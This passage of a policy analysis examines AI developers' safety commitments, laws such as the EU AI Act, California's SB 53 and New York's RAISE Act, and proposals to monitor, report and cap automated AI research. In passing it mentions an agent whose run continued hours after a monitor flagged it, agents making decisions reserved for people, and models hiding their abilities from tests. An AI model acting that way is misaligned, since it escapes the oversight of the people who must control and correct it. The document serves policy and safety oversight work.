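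Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses if the company no longer thinks it has a significant lead, so the commitment would never apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic can also pause whenever it chooses. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This shows that the company can slow down without a commitment, but not that it will when a delay would hurt it more.

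The rewrite also replaced fixed sets of controls with safety arguments. Previously, a model that reached a given level needed that level's safeguards. Now a developer "should make a strong argument" that, for example, its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic says it made this change because it can't yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. OpenAI's experience in August supports this reasoning, because the company was still defining many of its new security requirements in the weeks after the incident.

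But an argument is harder to check than a list. An auditor can confirm that two people must approve access to a model's weights, but judging whether a case for safety is strong takes expertise and confidential evidence. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks outside bodies with authority over all of them should decide. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks other developers already impose.

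Anthropic's case for flexible safeguards is stronger than its case for dropping the pause. A company could let the content of a safety argument vary and still promise to stop if an independent reviewer rejected it. It could also make a conditional promise easier to check by stating which competitors and what evidence would satisfy the condition, such as a public pause by two of three named companies.

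### What the laws use

Laws avoid some of the collective problem because they bind competitors too. But they mostly decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, not by what the models can do. Their capability anchors appear later, in the definitions of danger.

| Rule | Models covered | Words used for the danger | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, or designated by the European Commission | Criteria include benchmarks, the number of tasks and the "level of autonomy and scalability" | Tasks and autonomy |
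| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk whose developers sign the code | Risk tiers based on "model capabilities" | The developer chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | "Expert-level assistance" with weapons, or attacks with "no meaningful human oversight" | A role and autonomy, plus deaths or damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, with a separate rule for models derived from them | Serious crimes with "no meaningful human intervention", or weapons | Autonomy, plus deaths or damage |

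The EU code comes closest to the calculation above. Developers that sign it define their own risk tiers, but they must estimate when their models will reach the next tier and include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements.

California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, but lets them choose the thresholds. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

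This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can break the law by failing to keep a promise but not by making a weak one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's safety and accountability provisions as vague and notes that it neither prohibits releasing dangerous models nor requires independent audits. The bill New York's legislature passed went further, forbidding releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

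Computing power is easy to count and hard to redefine, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But computing power becomes a worse guide to harm as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. An equally dangerous model would then be well below California's threshold and barely above Europe's.

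The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The law as passed instead has a state department recommend changes each year, which keeps the decision with elected legislators but makes it slower.

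### Proposals to report and limit automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that neither California's law nor the EU code does much to reveal how far companies have automated AI research. The report suggests that companies could give detailed indicators to the government and general ones to the public. Benchmarks can give earlier warning than company records, because AI gains an ability before companies adopt it, but company records reflect real use.

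Toner and colleagues also warn that compulsory reporting could backfire. Companies now share some information with officials informally, and a legal duty to report might make their lawyers more cautious about doing so. A law could also keep requiring an indicator after it had stopped being useful. These are good reasons to let an agency update the list of indicators, but they do little to justify voluntary reporting, since companies can stop reporting when the numbers become embarrassing.

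In work from the research organization GovAI, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start by tracking AI's permissions and its use in high-stakes decisions. Apollo Research's Pistillo and colleagues base their proposal on automation levels from 0 to 5, unlike Chan and colleagues or CSET. Pistillo and colleagues also report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reports mandatory.

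Apollo's proposal also covers permissions. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and disclose any case where an agent made one anyway. They would also report how long people take to deal with suspicious activity. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and a company could review only 50 a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as an alarm.

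A report doesn't restrict anything by itself, so California's agency would also have powers to act, according to a November announcement from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The announcement doesn't specify what level of automation would trigger the cap.

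Amodei's November outline for federal legislation, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This is a permission rule with a clear action, and the wait would cover a third to a half of the 180 days in the earlier example. But someone has to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing several modest improvements instead.

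California legislators have since proposed a similar measure, SB 27, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB*. The bill, introduced on December 7, would limit the share of computing power going to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. It could also lead to limits on how fast AI's abilities advance. A limit on total research computing would address the substitution that followed OpenAI's restrictions. Mowshowitz supports the bill because of the urgency, but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier for fear that the government would apply it badly or too aggressively.

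### Combining the anchors

No single anchor meets every need, so a commitment can use several, each for a different purpose. Such a commitment for AI that could attack company networks might look like this.

| Purpose | Measure | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | An outside tester finds that a model completes half of a set of attack steps | Finish listed safeguards within 180 days |
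| Enforceable rule | No agent may use the internet except through a monitored connection | Shut down any agent that breaks the rule, and keep the rule until the tester approves the safeguards |
| Statement of the danger | AI could do the work of a professional team breaking into a defended network | Stop development and release until an independent reviewer accepts the safety case |

Task tests suit the alarm because the company can easily repeat them on every model. Permissions suit the enforceable rule because an inspector can check the settings and logs on any day without having to decide how capable the model is. The statement of the danger explains what the tests and permissions are for. When models score near the maximum on the attack tests, the company can use the statement to decide what the replacement tests must measure, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a revision is a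 correction or an excuse. For automated AI research, the statement could describe a measured effect, such as a doubled rate of progress, instead of a role.

A company's rule for combining measures matters as much as its choice of measures. Three measures might each detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, with independent errors. If any one of them can trigger action, the company catches 99% of real dangers but has a false alarm 27% of the time. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the company then misses about half of the real dangers. In practice, measures often fail together, for instance when a model hides its abilities, so a combination will usually do worse than this.

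One objection is the cost. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered only one danger at one company. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones. Small developers could reasonably start with cheap tests and strict permissions, then add the rest if those tests show warning signs.

The other objection is that more measures make it easier for a company to choose a convenient one. It could dismiss the task test as saturated, call the job description ambiguous and wait for an effect that nobody can measure yet. A single plain threshold would be easier for the public to follow and harder for the company to explain away. This objection is decisive against a framework that lets the company weigh all the evidence and reach an overall judgment. It is much weaker when each measure triggers its own action regardless of the results on the others.

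Some false alarms will remain, so the company's first response should be a step that would be acceptable even if the alarm proved false, such as starting work on safeguards. If the company thinks an alarm is false, it can ask the outside tester to cancel the deadline, but it should keep working to meet it until the tester decides.
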